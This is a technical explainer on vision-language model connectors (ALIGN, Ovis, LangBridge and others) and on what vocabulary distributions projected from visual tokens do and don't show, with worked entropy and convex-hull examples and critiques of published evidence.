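# Projecting visual features onto a language model's vocabulary: what the token distributions show

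## How an image enters a language model and how a vector is read as words

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and can answer questions about a photograph. Its core is a language model trained on text, whose only input is a sequence of vectors, each a list of a few thousand numbers. For text, each vector represents a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For an image, other parts of the system produce vectors of the same length, and nobody specifies in advance what those vectors should mean.

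A researcher can translate a vector from an image into words by scoring every token in the language model's fixed vocabulary against it and turning the scores into weights. For example, a patch of fur might produce 40% "cat", 10% "fur", and the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. These weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, form a vocabulary distribution. The information it gives about the image depends on how the vector was produced and how the researcher scored the tokens against it.

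### From pixels to visual tokens

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes most current models as combining a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

The vision encoder, usually a transformer, divides the image into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and outputs one feature vector per patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, follow an image through LLaVA 1.5, an open model popular with interpretability researchers. LLaVA crops the image to a square and divides it into 576 patches, 24 rows of 24. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Each patch's vector can include information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of cat fur may also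 carry information about the rest of the cat. A word that looks wrong for a patch may therefore correctly describe its surroundings.

The connector is a trained module that maps each feature vector to the length the language model expects, producing a visual token. It can be a single linear layer, a small multilayer network (an MLP), or a module that uses attention. The connector is usually much smaller than the language model, which holds more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5. A connector can also combine several patches into one visual token. In Qwen3-VL, it merges the features of each 2×2 block of patches into a single token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

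The system then places the visual tokens in the same sequence as the vectors for the user's text. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". Each layer of the language model in turn updates every vector in the sequence. Within a layer, attention copies information between positions and a feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In LLaVA the image precedes the question, so the hidden states of the visual tokens do not depend on the question. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats.

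*AlignVLM* (Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) calls the design above shallow fusion. Some models instead use what the paper calls deep fusion, where developers add new layers inside the language model to bring in the image features.

DeepStack, a more recent design, complicates this kind of reading because it feeds visual features in at the input and again a few layers up. Qwen3-VL uses a version that adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the hidden states of its first three language-model layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph, either for the input only or for the later entry points only, and then asked the model about the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers and recolouring at the later entry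 points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the input changed 5% of the answers and recolouring at the later entry points changed 63%. Reading only that model's input vectors as words would therefore miss the features that most affected its answers about colour.

### Two tables of word vectors

A language model's embedding matrix has |V| rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, where d is the length of each token's vector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a vector length of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so its embedding matrix has about 524 million entries.

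A text token enters the model by selecting its row of the embedding matrix. The textbook chapter *Transformers* describes this as multiplying a one-hot vector by the matrix. The one-hot vector has an entry for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. It is also a distribution over the vocabulary, with all its weight on one token. So a text token's distribution at the input is one-hot by construction, even if the model has learned nothing about the token.

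The connector computes a visual token's vector of d real numbers instead of looking it up in the table. In an ordinary model, nothing constrains where this vector lies relative to the table's rows. It may be close to one row, between several, or far from all of them. Masry and colleagues point out that an MLP connector learns its parameters from scratch and that nothing in its design aligns them with text embeddings. Any vocabulary distribution for a visual token therefore depends on the method used to read the vector, and different methods can give different distributions.

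The unembedding matrix, at the model's output, has d rows and |V| columns. Multiplying a final hidden state by it gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. Many models use the transpose of the embedding matrix here, which is known as weight tying. If a model has two separately trained matrices, comparing a vector with the embedding matrix is a different measurement from comparing it with the unembedding matrix.

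The shapes below are for 576 visual tokens, a 20-token text prompt and the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. The length of the encoder's feature vectors, d_v, depends on the encoder.

| Object | Shape | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the vision encoder | N × d_v | 576 × d_v |
| Visual tokens after the connector | N × d | 576 × 4,096 |
| Embedding matrix | \|V\| × d | 128,000 × 4,096 |
| Text embeddings of the prompt | M × d | 20 × 4,096 |
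| Input to the first layer | (N + M) × d | 596 × 4,096 |
| Unembedding matrix | d × \|V\| | 4,096 × 128,000 |
| Logits at one position | 1 × \|V\| | 1 × 128,000 |

Text tokens are one-hot only at the input. Once the layers have mixed in context, the hidden state of the word "bank" no longer equals any row of the embedding table. Near the top of the model, the state at a position usually represents the next word, as the *Transformers* chapter explains. A fair comparison between text and images therefore has to take both at the same depth. Comparing a text token's input embedding with a visual token's hidden state from layer 20 would exaggerate the difference.

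### Why anyone expected words

The usual training objective doesn't require visual tokens to resemble words. Developers give the model an image with a caption, compute the probability it assigns to each token of the caption, and adjust the trainable weights to raise that probability. Any vector that makes the right caption more probable serves this objective. Still, the training works even when the language model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and this is a reason to suspect that visual tokens are somewhat word-like.

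Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They froze a language model of 7 billion parameters and trained a vision encoder from scratch on about three million captioned images, passing the error signal back through the frozen model. The encoder in their system, Frozen, pooled the whole image into one vector, which a linear map turned into two visual tokens, so there were no patch-level tokens. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no worked examples in the prompt and 38.2% with four.

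A language model can guess that bananas are yellow without an image, so those scores need a baseline. A version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so the images added about three to five points. Letting the language model's weights change during training lowered the scores to 24.0% and 29.2%, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute to the small amount of captioned data compared with the text the model had learned from. Frozen's entire vision encoder was trainable, so its features could adapt to the language model during training. Later papers that list it among models with only a small trained connector therefore aren't quite right.

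In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze both the vision encoder and the language model, GPT-J, and trained one linear layer between them. Depending on the encoder, that layer took 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers or 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers and mapped each to a vector of the 4,096 numbers GPT-J expects. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and discard directions, but it can't do much computation, so whatever the language model used had to be in the encoder's features already. Without examples, the system answered 33.3% of visual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for a blind model. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also kept both models frozen and learned only linear layers, including some that map from text into visual space.

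The result has held up with newer components, though it has limits. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a linear connector to join a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The combined model scored 39.6% on GQA, another set of questions about images, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA 1.5. The gap reflects both the larger size of LLaVA's language model and its fine-tuning.

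CLIP's encoder learned from captions, which may partly explain why a language model can use its features. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained MLP connectors between three frozen language models and three frozen encoders, one of which, DINOv2, had learned from images without any text. An automated judge rated the models' captions on a scale from 1 to 10. Models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4, while those with the two text-trained encoders averaged 6.8. Training the encoder with text therefore helps a good deal, but a frozen language model can get some use out of features learned without it.

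Krojer and colleagues start by asking why this should be so easy. Language models may be general-purpose computers that can process almost any input after light adaptation. Another possibility is that vision models and language models, though trained separately, end up with a similar structure, so a simple map can carry one onto the other. The second idea fits better with visual tokens landing near words of matching meaning, but neither idea requires them to. Neo and colleagues began from earlier work that had found the connector's output meaningless when decoded through the vocabulary.

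Most current models also don't keep the language model frozen throughout training. The Qwen Team first trained only Qwen3-VL's connectors, on about 67 billion tokens, then unfroze everything and trained on roughly two trillion more. A language model trained on images for that long may have learned to handle vectors that don't resemble any word.

### Measuring similarity and spread

Four formulas recur in this research.

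Softmax turns a list of scores into a distribution. If token i has score zᵢ, its weight is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Every weight is positive, even for absurd tokens, and the weights sum to one. How evenly they spread depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Multiplying the scores by five raises the first weight above 0.99 without changing the ranking.

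Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors x and y and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It ignores length, which is useful here because visual tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, as Neo and colleagues note. Cosine similarities can be negative and don't sum to one, so they aren't a distribution. To turn them into weights, a researcher has to choose a scale and apply a softmax.

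Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where a token with zero weight contributes nothing. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of tokens: the size of the evenly weighted set that would have the same entropy. Take a vocabulary of four words.

| Token | cat | dog | grass | sky | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
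| Split 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |

For the split token, the sum is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2. The maximum for Llama 3's vocabulary is ln 128,000, about 11.8. A distribution is sparse if its effective number is low and dense if it is high.

The effective number depends heavily on the scale of the scores. In the softmax example, the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 give an effective number of about 2.9, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 1.04. A claim that visual tokens are dense therefore means little without the scale of the scores. Entropy also does not depend on what the words mean. An even split between "cat" and "dog" has the same entropy as an even split between "cat" and "sky", and a vocabulary that lists "cat", "Cat" and "cats" separately can make a clear reading look spread out.

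### Three ways to get words from a visual token

Some connectors, such as Masry and colleagues' ALIGN, compute a distribution over the vocabulary and build the visual token from it. In models without such a connector, a researcher can compare the visual token with the rows of the embedding matrix, usually by cosine similarity, and list the closest words. The researcher can also use the logit lens, which passes the token's hidden state at some layer through the unembedding matrix as if it were the final hidden state.

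Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens compares visual vectors with the hidden states of words in real sentences instead of with word embeddings. When the connector computes the distribution, the distribution's weights are part of the model's own calculation, so changing them changes the vector the language model receives. The other readings are measurements from outside and don't affect how the model runs.

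## Connectors that build visual tokens out of word embeddings

Masry and colleagues designed the ALIGN connector for AlignVLM, a family of models meant to read scanned documents better. They were concerned that an unconstrained connector can produce vectors unlike any the language model processed during text training, and that the language model performs poorly on such vectors.

### How ALIGN computes a visual token

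ALIGN starts from the encoder's feature vector for one patch, f, and takes six steps.

1. A linear layer, W₁, maps f to a vector of length d, the length of a word embedding.
2. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It usually also applies a learned scale and shift.
3. A second linear layer, W₂, has one row for each vocabulary token. Multiplying the vector by W₂ gives |V| scores, about 128,000 of them for Llama 3.
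4. A second layer normalisation treats those |V| scores in the same way.
5. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
6. ALIGN multiplies each token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results.

With eᵢ for the embedding of token i, the whole calculation is

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ LayerNorm(W₁ f)))

v = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ,

where p is the vocabulary distribution and v is the visual token.

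Masry and colleagues initialize W₂ as a copy of the language-model head, also called the unembedding matrix. At the start of training, ALIGN therefore scores a projected image feature against the vocabulary much as the language model scores a final hidden state. They expected this initialization to encourage the connector to reuse the meanings of words. W₁ still has to learn which image features should score highly for which words, and training can move W₂ away from the copy.

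To illustrate the second half of the calculation, suppose the vocabulary has four words with embeddings of length two, and W₂ gives the scores 6, 4, 2 and 0. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 2.24. The example leaves out the learned scale and shift.

| Token | Score | After normalisation | Weight | Embedding | Weight × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 1.34 | 0.61 | (1, 0) | (0.61, 0) |
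| dog | 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) |
| grass | 2 | −0.45 | 0.10 | (−1, 0) | (−0.10, 0) |
| sky | 0 | −1.34 | 0.04 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.04) |

The last column sums to the visual token, v = (0.51, 0.21). Without the second normalisation, the softmax would have given "cat" a weight of 0.86, so this step affects how widely the weights spread.

### Why the result lies in the convex hull

The convex hull of the word embeddings is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. A softmax always produces such weights, so every token ALIGN produces lies in the hull, regardless of the image or the learned values of W₁ and W₂.

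In the example, the hull is a diamond with the four embeddings at its corners. A point is inside if the absolute values of its two coordinates sum to at most 1, and for v they sum to 0.72. An MLP connector could output (2, 0), but ALIGN couldn't with any choice of weights. The constraint also limits length, because a weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. Ordinary visual tokens are typically much longer than text tokens and often exceed that limit.

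Masry and colleagues describe the hull as the part of the space that the language model can interpret effectively. The geometry doesn't support a claim that strong. During training on text, the model receives individual word embeddings, never averages of them. An average of thousands of embeddings lies in the hull but could still be unlike any input from that training. Whether the model can use such averages has to be tested, and it could learn to use them during training on images.

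The language model also never receives the distribution p, only the average v, and different distributions can have the same average. In the toy example, weights of 0.65 for "cat", 0.21 for "dog", 0.14 for "grass" and 0 for "sky" also give (0.51, 0.21). The model would behave identically in both cases, although only one distribution gives "sky" any weight. Whenever a vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has numbers, as in Llama 3, infinitely many distributions produce any given ALIGN token. The individual weights therefore show how the connector made the vector, but a small weight may not reflect any information the language model has about the patch.

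### Ovis: a table of visual words without names

ALIGN had a predecessor that also averages the rows of a table. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ovis*, gave the model a second embedding table just for images. Its rows are called visual words, and there are 131,072 of them, about as many as a language model has text tokens. With r for the encoder's vector for a patch and uₖ for row k of the new table, the calculation is

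p = softmax(W r)

v = Σₖ pₖ uₖ.

The last step is the same as ALIGN's, and the distribution again determines the language model's input. But the rows are learned during training rather than taken from the language model's vocabulary, so they have no names. A researcher who finds that visual word 70,412 has a high weight for a patch still has to look at many images to guess what that word stands for. The resulting tokens lie in the convex hull of the visual table's rows, which could be anywhere relative to the text embeddings.

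Lu and colleagues kept the language model frozen for the first two of their three training stages. In the first, they trained the new table and W, along with the last block of the vision encoder, on captions. In the second, they extended training to the whole encoder and used longer descriptions. In the third, they trained everything, including the language model, on instruction data.

They argue that a patch can contain several visual patterns, so a single visual word would lose information, but they also describe the distributions as highly sparse. Their evidence is that across all the visual tokens from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, 0.22% of the weights were above 0.0001. With 131,072 visual words, that is an average of about 288 per visual token. Those 288 could hold nearly all of the total weight or only about 3%, since the other 130,000 or so weights can each be tiny and still add up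 to most of it. So the figure rules out an even spread, where every weight would be about 0.0000076, but it doesn't establish that a patch depends on just a few visual words. An entropy or a cumulative total of the weights would settle this.

Lu and colleagues compared the Ovis connector with a two-layer MLP, widened to have the same number of parameters, using the same encoder, 7-billion-parameter language model and datasets. Ovis scored higher on every benchmark, with an average relative improvement of 8.8%. On MMStar, whose questions can't be answered without the image, it scored 44.3 against 41.1. The connector wasn't the only difference, though, because the MLP model followed LLaVA's training recipe and Ovis followed its own three stages.

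### LangBridge: a distribution that moves between models

Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, went back to the language model's own words, after looking at which word embeddings lie near the output of ordinary connectors. Their connector computes

p = W · MLP(r)

v = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ.

The sum runs over 19,200 tokens. Liao and colleagues chose these from the tokens that the Llama and Qwen vocabularies share, keeping those that occur most often in two sets of image descriptions. As in ALIGN, the embeddings belong to the language model, and the distribution is used to compute the model's input.

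Liao and colleagues call p a probability distribution, but their formula for it has no softmax. If the implementation follows the formula, the weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. A visual token could then be "cat" minus half of "dog", and it could lie well outside the convex hull of the word embeddings. The paper's phrase "linear combinations" is accurate with or without a softmax.

A connector trained with one language model outputs weights for 19,200 tokens, and a second language model has its own embeddings for the same tokens. Liao and colleagues can therefore combine these weights with the second model's embeddings to get visual tokens of the right length for that model, which they couldn't do with an MLP's output.

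They trained a connector with Qwen2-0.5B and moved it to Llama 3 8B, which they then fine-tuned on instruction data. This model scored 64.1 on the GQA image questions and 70.1 on MMBench, a broader multiple-choice test. Llama 3 with an MLP connector trained for it from the start scored 63.2 and 71.0. Moving the connector to larger Qwen models also gave close results on most benchmarks, but scores on MME were consistently a few per cent lower.

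This is better evidence for word-like content than a benchmark score alone. If the weights were an arbitrary code that worked only with the exact positions of Qwen's embeddings, replacing those embeddings should scramble it. But fine-tuning weakens this argument, because 665,000 instruction examples give the second model plenty of opportunity to learn a scrambled code. Liao and colleagues compare the transferred connector with a fully trained MLP, but not with a LangBridge connector that starts from random weights at the fine-tuning stage. That comparison would show how much the transfer contributed.

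Longer word lists didn't clearly help. Lengthening the list from 19,200 to 32,000 tokens raised one transferred model's MMBench score from 71.0 to 72.7 but lowered its MME score from 1,904 to 1,832. Presumably the most frequent tokens already provide enough different directions to combine.

### Visual words as a training target

The distribution can also influence training without entering the model's input. In *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Tokens*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the image positions in a sequence as well as the text. The training target at each text position is a word. An image patch has no correct word, so they used a distribution over the vocabulary as the target. They call these distributions "visual tokens", and the paper's earlier title used "visual words". But other papers use "visual token" for a vector, and Ovis uses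 "visual words" for table rows.

An ordinary MLP connector produces the visual token x, and x goes into the language model unchanged. Beside it, an extra linear layer computes

p = softmax(W x)

over the language model's own vocabulary. The language model produces a distribution q at its output for the image positions. The additional loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

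which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Peng and colleagues average it over the image positions and add it to the usual loss on text.

Image patches don't come with word labels, so Peng and colleagues derive p from the model's own earlier predictions. After training a conventional vision-language model, they show it images without text and train only the extra layer to match the model's outputs. They then freeze the extra layer and use its distributions as targets for further training of the language model. A target that gives "roof" a high weight therefore reflects what the model already tended to output there, as approximated by a linear layer.

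With Mistral as the language model, the score on MMBench rose from 70.0 without the visual loss to 80.6 with it. With Vicuna, the changes were small, and scores fell slightly on two of the nine benchmarks. The Vicuna baseline's scores are identical to those published for LLaVA 1.5 on all nine benchmarks. LLaVA 1.5 had one round of training on the 665,000 instruction examples, while Peng and colleagues' model had two, so some of the improvement may come from the second round.

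In a side experiment, Peng and colleagues did feed the distribution to the model, replacing each x with Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ, as ALIGN does, and keeping the other settings the same. All nine scores fell, most of them slightly. GQA fell from 62.7 to 61.6, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 57.6 to 54.5. The Chinese version of MMBench fell by more than six points. A weighted average of word embeddings can therefore carry most of what this model needs from an image, but restricting the visual input to such averages lowered the scores here. Peng and colleagues accept that mapping images into the space of words loses information, and they suspect that a single linear layer is too simple. Their extra layer had also learned to imitate the model's output, unlike ALIGN, which learns to produce useful input.

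| Method | Word list | Role of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | The language model's full vocabulary | Builds the visual token |
| Ovis | A separate table of 131,072 learned visual words | Builds the visual token |
| LangBridge | 19,200 tokens from the language model's vocabulary | Builds the visual token |
| Peng and colleagues | The language model's full vocabulary | Shapes the loss; builds the visual token only in a side experiment |

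### How ALIGN compares with other connectors

Masry and colleagues compared four connectors by training a model based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with each one, using the same training configuration. The connectors were ALIGN, Ovis, an MLP and the Perceiver Resampler, which uses attention and a fixed set of learned vectors to collect information from the image features. The average covers nine benchmarks of documents, charts, tables and text in images, three of which are shown separately here.

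| Connector | Average of nine | DocVQA | TableVQA | DeepForm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 58.81 | 79.63 | 60.10 | 63.49 |
| Ovis | 54.72 | 74.68 | 53.93 | 58.02 |
| MLP | 53.06 | 71.46 | 50.96 | 62.07 |
| Perceiver Resampler | 50.68 | 69.08 | 47.76 | 57.08 |

ALIGN came first on all nine, beating the MLP by 1.4 to 9.7 points. It also lost much less accuracy than the MLP when Masry and colleagues added random noise to the image features.

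Another of their tests suggests that averaging words doesn't blur fine visual detail. The model has to read partly covered text from the parts of the letters that remain visible. ALIGN beat the MLP by 14.41 points on the easy version and 10.18 on the hard one. Masry and colleagues suggest that ALIGN may favour common tokens, because the model read "Gorden" as "Garden" and "Llanengan" as "Llanongan". The first mistake fits this idea, though a language model that guesses likely words could make it with any connector. The second doesn't obviously fit, since "Llanongan" isn't a common word.

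Masry and colleagues also report that ALIGN's gains over earlier connectors are larger on documents and when training data is scarce. According to *AlignVLM Presentation slides*, the model in the low-data runs learned from LLaVA's 585,000 captioned images and then 779,000 instruction examples. The first stage of the main runs alone used 8.1 million captioned images. The kind of data also differed, since the main runs used collections made for documents, so the smaller amount may not be the only reason for the larger gains.

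### What the higher scores establish

These results are good evidence that the constraint helps a model learn, and the reported low-data gains suggest it helps more when there are few examples. ALIGN's outputs start in a usable region of the embedding space, which an MLP has to learn to reach. The size of the benefit on documents also makes sense if the link to words matters, since a patch of a scanned page may contain part of a word. LangBridge, which Liao and colleagues tested mostly on general images, scored about the same as an MLP on GQA (64.0 against 63.2 with Llama 3, and 62.9 against 62.7 with Qwen2.5-7B).

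The two papers' training settings may explain part of this difference. In the first stage, Masry and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter models with a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Liao and colleagues trained their MLPs at 0.001 in the first stage, a hundred times higher, as did Peng and colleagues. For LangBridge, Liao and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.00002. If connectors that average embeddings train better with small steps and MLPs with large ones, using the same settings for both isn't quite a fair comparison. ALIGN is also large, because W₂ has as many weights as the unembedding matrix, and it starts from a pretrained copy of that matrix. Lu and colleagues matched the size of their MLP to Ovis, which removes the size advantage from their comparison.

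None of this requires the language model to treat a patch as its highest-weighted words. Ovis, whose table rows don't correspond to words, beat the MLP in Lu and colleagues' comparison and narrowly beat it in Masry and colleagues'. So averaging the rows of a table seems to help somewhat even without words. ALIGN's further lead of about four points over Ovis could come from the meanings of the word embeddings, but it could equally come from starting with a well-trained table and having less to learn. Training ALIGN with the same embeddings, but shuffling which weight multiplies which embedding and starting W₂ from scratch, could separate these explanations. This would keep the hull the same but remove the initial link between scores and words.

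The main runs make the question harder to answer, because Masry and colleagues trained the full model, not just the connector. They trained the vision encoder, ALIGN and the language model together in the first two stages, and froze only the encoder in the third. They found that this improved performance and made ALIGN's training more stable. But it also gave the language model millions of examples from which to learn what particular averages of embeddings stand for in an image. It could learn, for example, that a certain mixture of punctuation marks indicates a blank margin, even though ordinary text doesn't use punctuation that way. A list of the highest-weighted words would then show which embeddings contribute most to the visual token, but not how the model interprets it.

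## What the distribution averaged over image patches shows

ALIGN computes a vocabulary distribution for every patch, so its developers could check directly which words the weights fall on. Masry and colleagues ran 100 document images through AlignVLM's vision encoder and connector and averaged the distributions of all the patches. With N for the number of patches and pₙᵢ for the weight that patch n gives to token i, the patch-averaged distribution gives token i a weight of

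p̄ᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ.

The highest of the 128,000 averaged weights was 0.0118, a little over 1%. Masry and colleagues describe the distribution as dense, and they argue that a patch contains more information than one or a few words can hold. That would explain a dense distribution for a single patch. But they measured an average over many patches, which can be dense even if each patch puts all its weight on one token.

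### Different patches, same average

Take an image of four patches and the vocabulary of "cat", "dog", "grass" and "sky". The weights below are in that order.

| Patch | One-hot patches | Uniform patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

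You can't tell from the bottom row alone whether the image had one-hot patches, each with a clear name, or uniform patches, with no clear names.

Entropy makes the difference exact. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of patch n from the average is

Dₙ = Σᵢ pₙᵢ ln(pₙᵢ / p̄ᵢ) = −H(pₙ) − Σᵢ pₙᵢ ln p̄ᵢ.

Taking the mean over all patches replaces pₙᵢ in the last sum with p̄ᵢ, which turns that term into the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

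H(p̄) = mean of H(pₙ) + mean of Dₙ.

The entropy of the average therefore comes from both the spread of weight within each patch and the differences between patches. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which two patches split their weight between "cat" and "dog" and the other two split theirs between "grass" and "sky".

| Patches | Mean entropy of a patch | Mean divergence from the average | Entropy of the average |
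|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Two words each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Neither term can be negative, so the averaged distribution is at least as dense as the patch distributions are on average. If it had been sparse, the patch distributions would have had to be sparse too. But Masry and colleagues found a dense average, which is possible whether the individual patch distributions are dense or sparse.

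The more the patches vary, the more of the density their differences can explain, and work on other models suggests that they vary a lot. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the share of visual tokens carrying meaning tied to an object in the image peaks below 7%. Krojer and colleagues measured how similar each visual token at layer 16 was to its closest match among words in context. When they combined Llama 3 or Qwen2 with a CLIP encoder, the similarities formed two clusters, around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. They suggest that the higher cluster may be the prominent content of the image and the lower one the background.

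AlignVLM uses a different encoder, SigLIP, and Krojer and colleagues' models with SigLIP tended to have one cluster, so AlignVLM's patches may not fall into two groups. They could still differ greatly, since two visual tokens can be equally similar to their closest words even if one token's closest word is "invoice" and the other's is "giraffe".

### What a maximum of 0.0118 implies

Some conclusions do follow from the maximum by arithmetic, although Masry and colleagues don't draw them.

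If no token has more than 0.0118 of the weight, the weight must be spread over at least 1/0.0118, or about 85, tokens. The entropy of the average is then at least −ln 0.0118, or about 4.44 nats, which corresponds to the same effective number of tokens. But the distribution is far from even. The highest weight is about 1,500 times the 0.0000078 each token would get if the weight were spread evenly over 128,000 tokens.

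The maximum also limits how many patches can share a dominant word. Suppose that a fraction f of the patches each give some token a weight of at least w. Those patches alone contribute f × w to the token's average, so

f ≤ 0.0118 / w.

f is at most 2.4% for a weight of one half and at most 1.3% for a weight of 0.9. This rules out, for instance, a connector that maps most of a page's patches to the same comma token.

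A maximum of 0.0118 in the averaged distribution doesn't limit how many patches have a dominant word. Every patch in the 100 documents could be one-hot, as long as no more than 1.18% of them had the same token. This is plausible, because a page of print has many different letters and words. The same maximum is equally compatible with patches that each spread their weight over thousands of tokens.

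### The 3,400 tokens that receive most of the weight

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Masry and colleagues report that about 3,400 tokens receive high averaged weights and that each of the others receives less than one in a million. In their presentation slides, they write that ALIGN "focuses on ~3.4K out of 128K tokens, ignoring the rest". This is consistent with describing the distribution as dense, because the average is dense within about 3% of the vocabulary and close to zero elsewhere.

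Each of the about 124,600 tokens outside the group has a weight below one in a million, so "nearly empty" is accurate for each token, though not necessarily for all of them together. If every weight were just under that limit, these tokens would together hold about 12% of the total. The real share could be much smaller.

The two published limits put the effective number of tokens in the average between 85 and about 7,800. The upper figure comes from spreading 87.5% of the weight evenly over the 3,400 tokens and the remaining 12.5% evenly over the others, which gives an entropy of about 8.96. The average's entropy is at least as high as the mean entropy of its patches, so that mean can't exceed 8.96 either, but it could be as low as zero.

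The nearly empty part of the distribution supports firmer conclusions about single patches than the dense part does, because an average of non-negative weights can be tiny only if the patches contributed very little in total. If a quarter of the patches had put half their weight outside the 3,400 tokens, the other tokens would hold at least 12.5% of the total, which is just over the ceiling. So at least three quarters of the patches put most of their weight on the 3,400 tokens.

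If the sample is small enough, the averages also show that no single patch was dominated by a token outside the 3,400. A patch that gave half its weight to one of those tokens would raise the token's average by 0.5/N, where N is the number of patches. With fewer than 500,000 patches, that increase would exceed one in a million. AlignVLM cuts each image into at most nine tiles, and in a separate experiment with small crops, Masry and colleagues got a 14×14 grid of features from each tile. If the tiles in this sample gave the same grid, the 100 images produced at most 176,400 patches, and none of them gave half its weight or more to a token outside the 3,400.

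Masry and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the other tokens. When they kept only the 3,400 embeddings in the connector, the average score on their nine document benchmarks was 58.69, compared with 58.81 for the full vocabulary. The weight on the other tokens, however large, therefore contributes almost nothing to these scores. Removing those tokens also makes the connector much smaller, because it no longer scores 128,000 tokens for every patch.

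The test also provides evidence about how ALIGN represents printed text. The answers to the benchmark questions are names, amounts and addresses, which presumably include many tokens that aren't among the 3,400. If so, the connector can't represent every printed word by giving a high weight to that word's own embedding. It must represent at least some words as combinations of other embeddings, which the language model has learned to turn back into the right text. The test doesn't show how many tokens these combinations include.

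It's less clear what is special about these 3,400 tokens. Masry and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most, and concluded that the 3,400 tokens "span the LLM's embedding space". A two-dimensional plot can't establish that for a space with thousands of dimensions, because points that are spread out along two directions may be bunched together along many of the others.

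The small loss in score is better evidence that the 3,400 embeddings provide enough variety for documents than that their meanings matter. Training ALIGN with 3,400 randomly chosen tokens would help test whether the meanings matter. If the random set did as well, the connector would mainly need enough different vectors to combine, and the words attached to them would be incidental.

### White patches and punctuation

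In the first version of the paper, Masry and colleagues also examined the tokens with the highest averaged weights. These tokens were mostly punctuation marks, and the researchers traced them to patches that are mostly white, which are common in documents. They suggest that the model "repurposes punctuation marks to represent whitespaces".

An appendix to that version gives examples from single patches. Masry and colleagues assembled a small set of image crops by hand, each with one word or a few visual elements, and printed the two highest-weighted tokens in every cell of the 14×14 grid. The tokens for white areas tended to be commas or full stops. The November 2025 version contains neither this appendix nor the discussion of punctuation.

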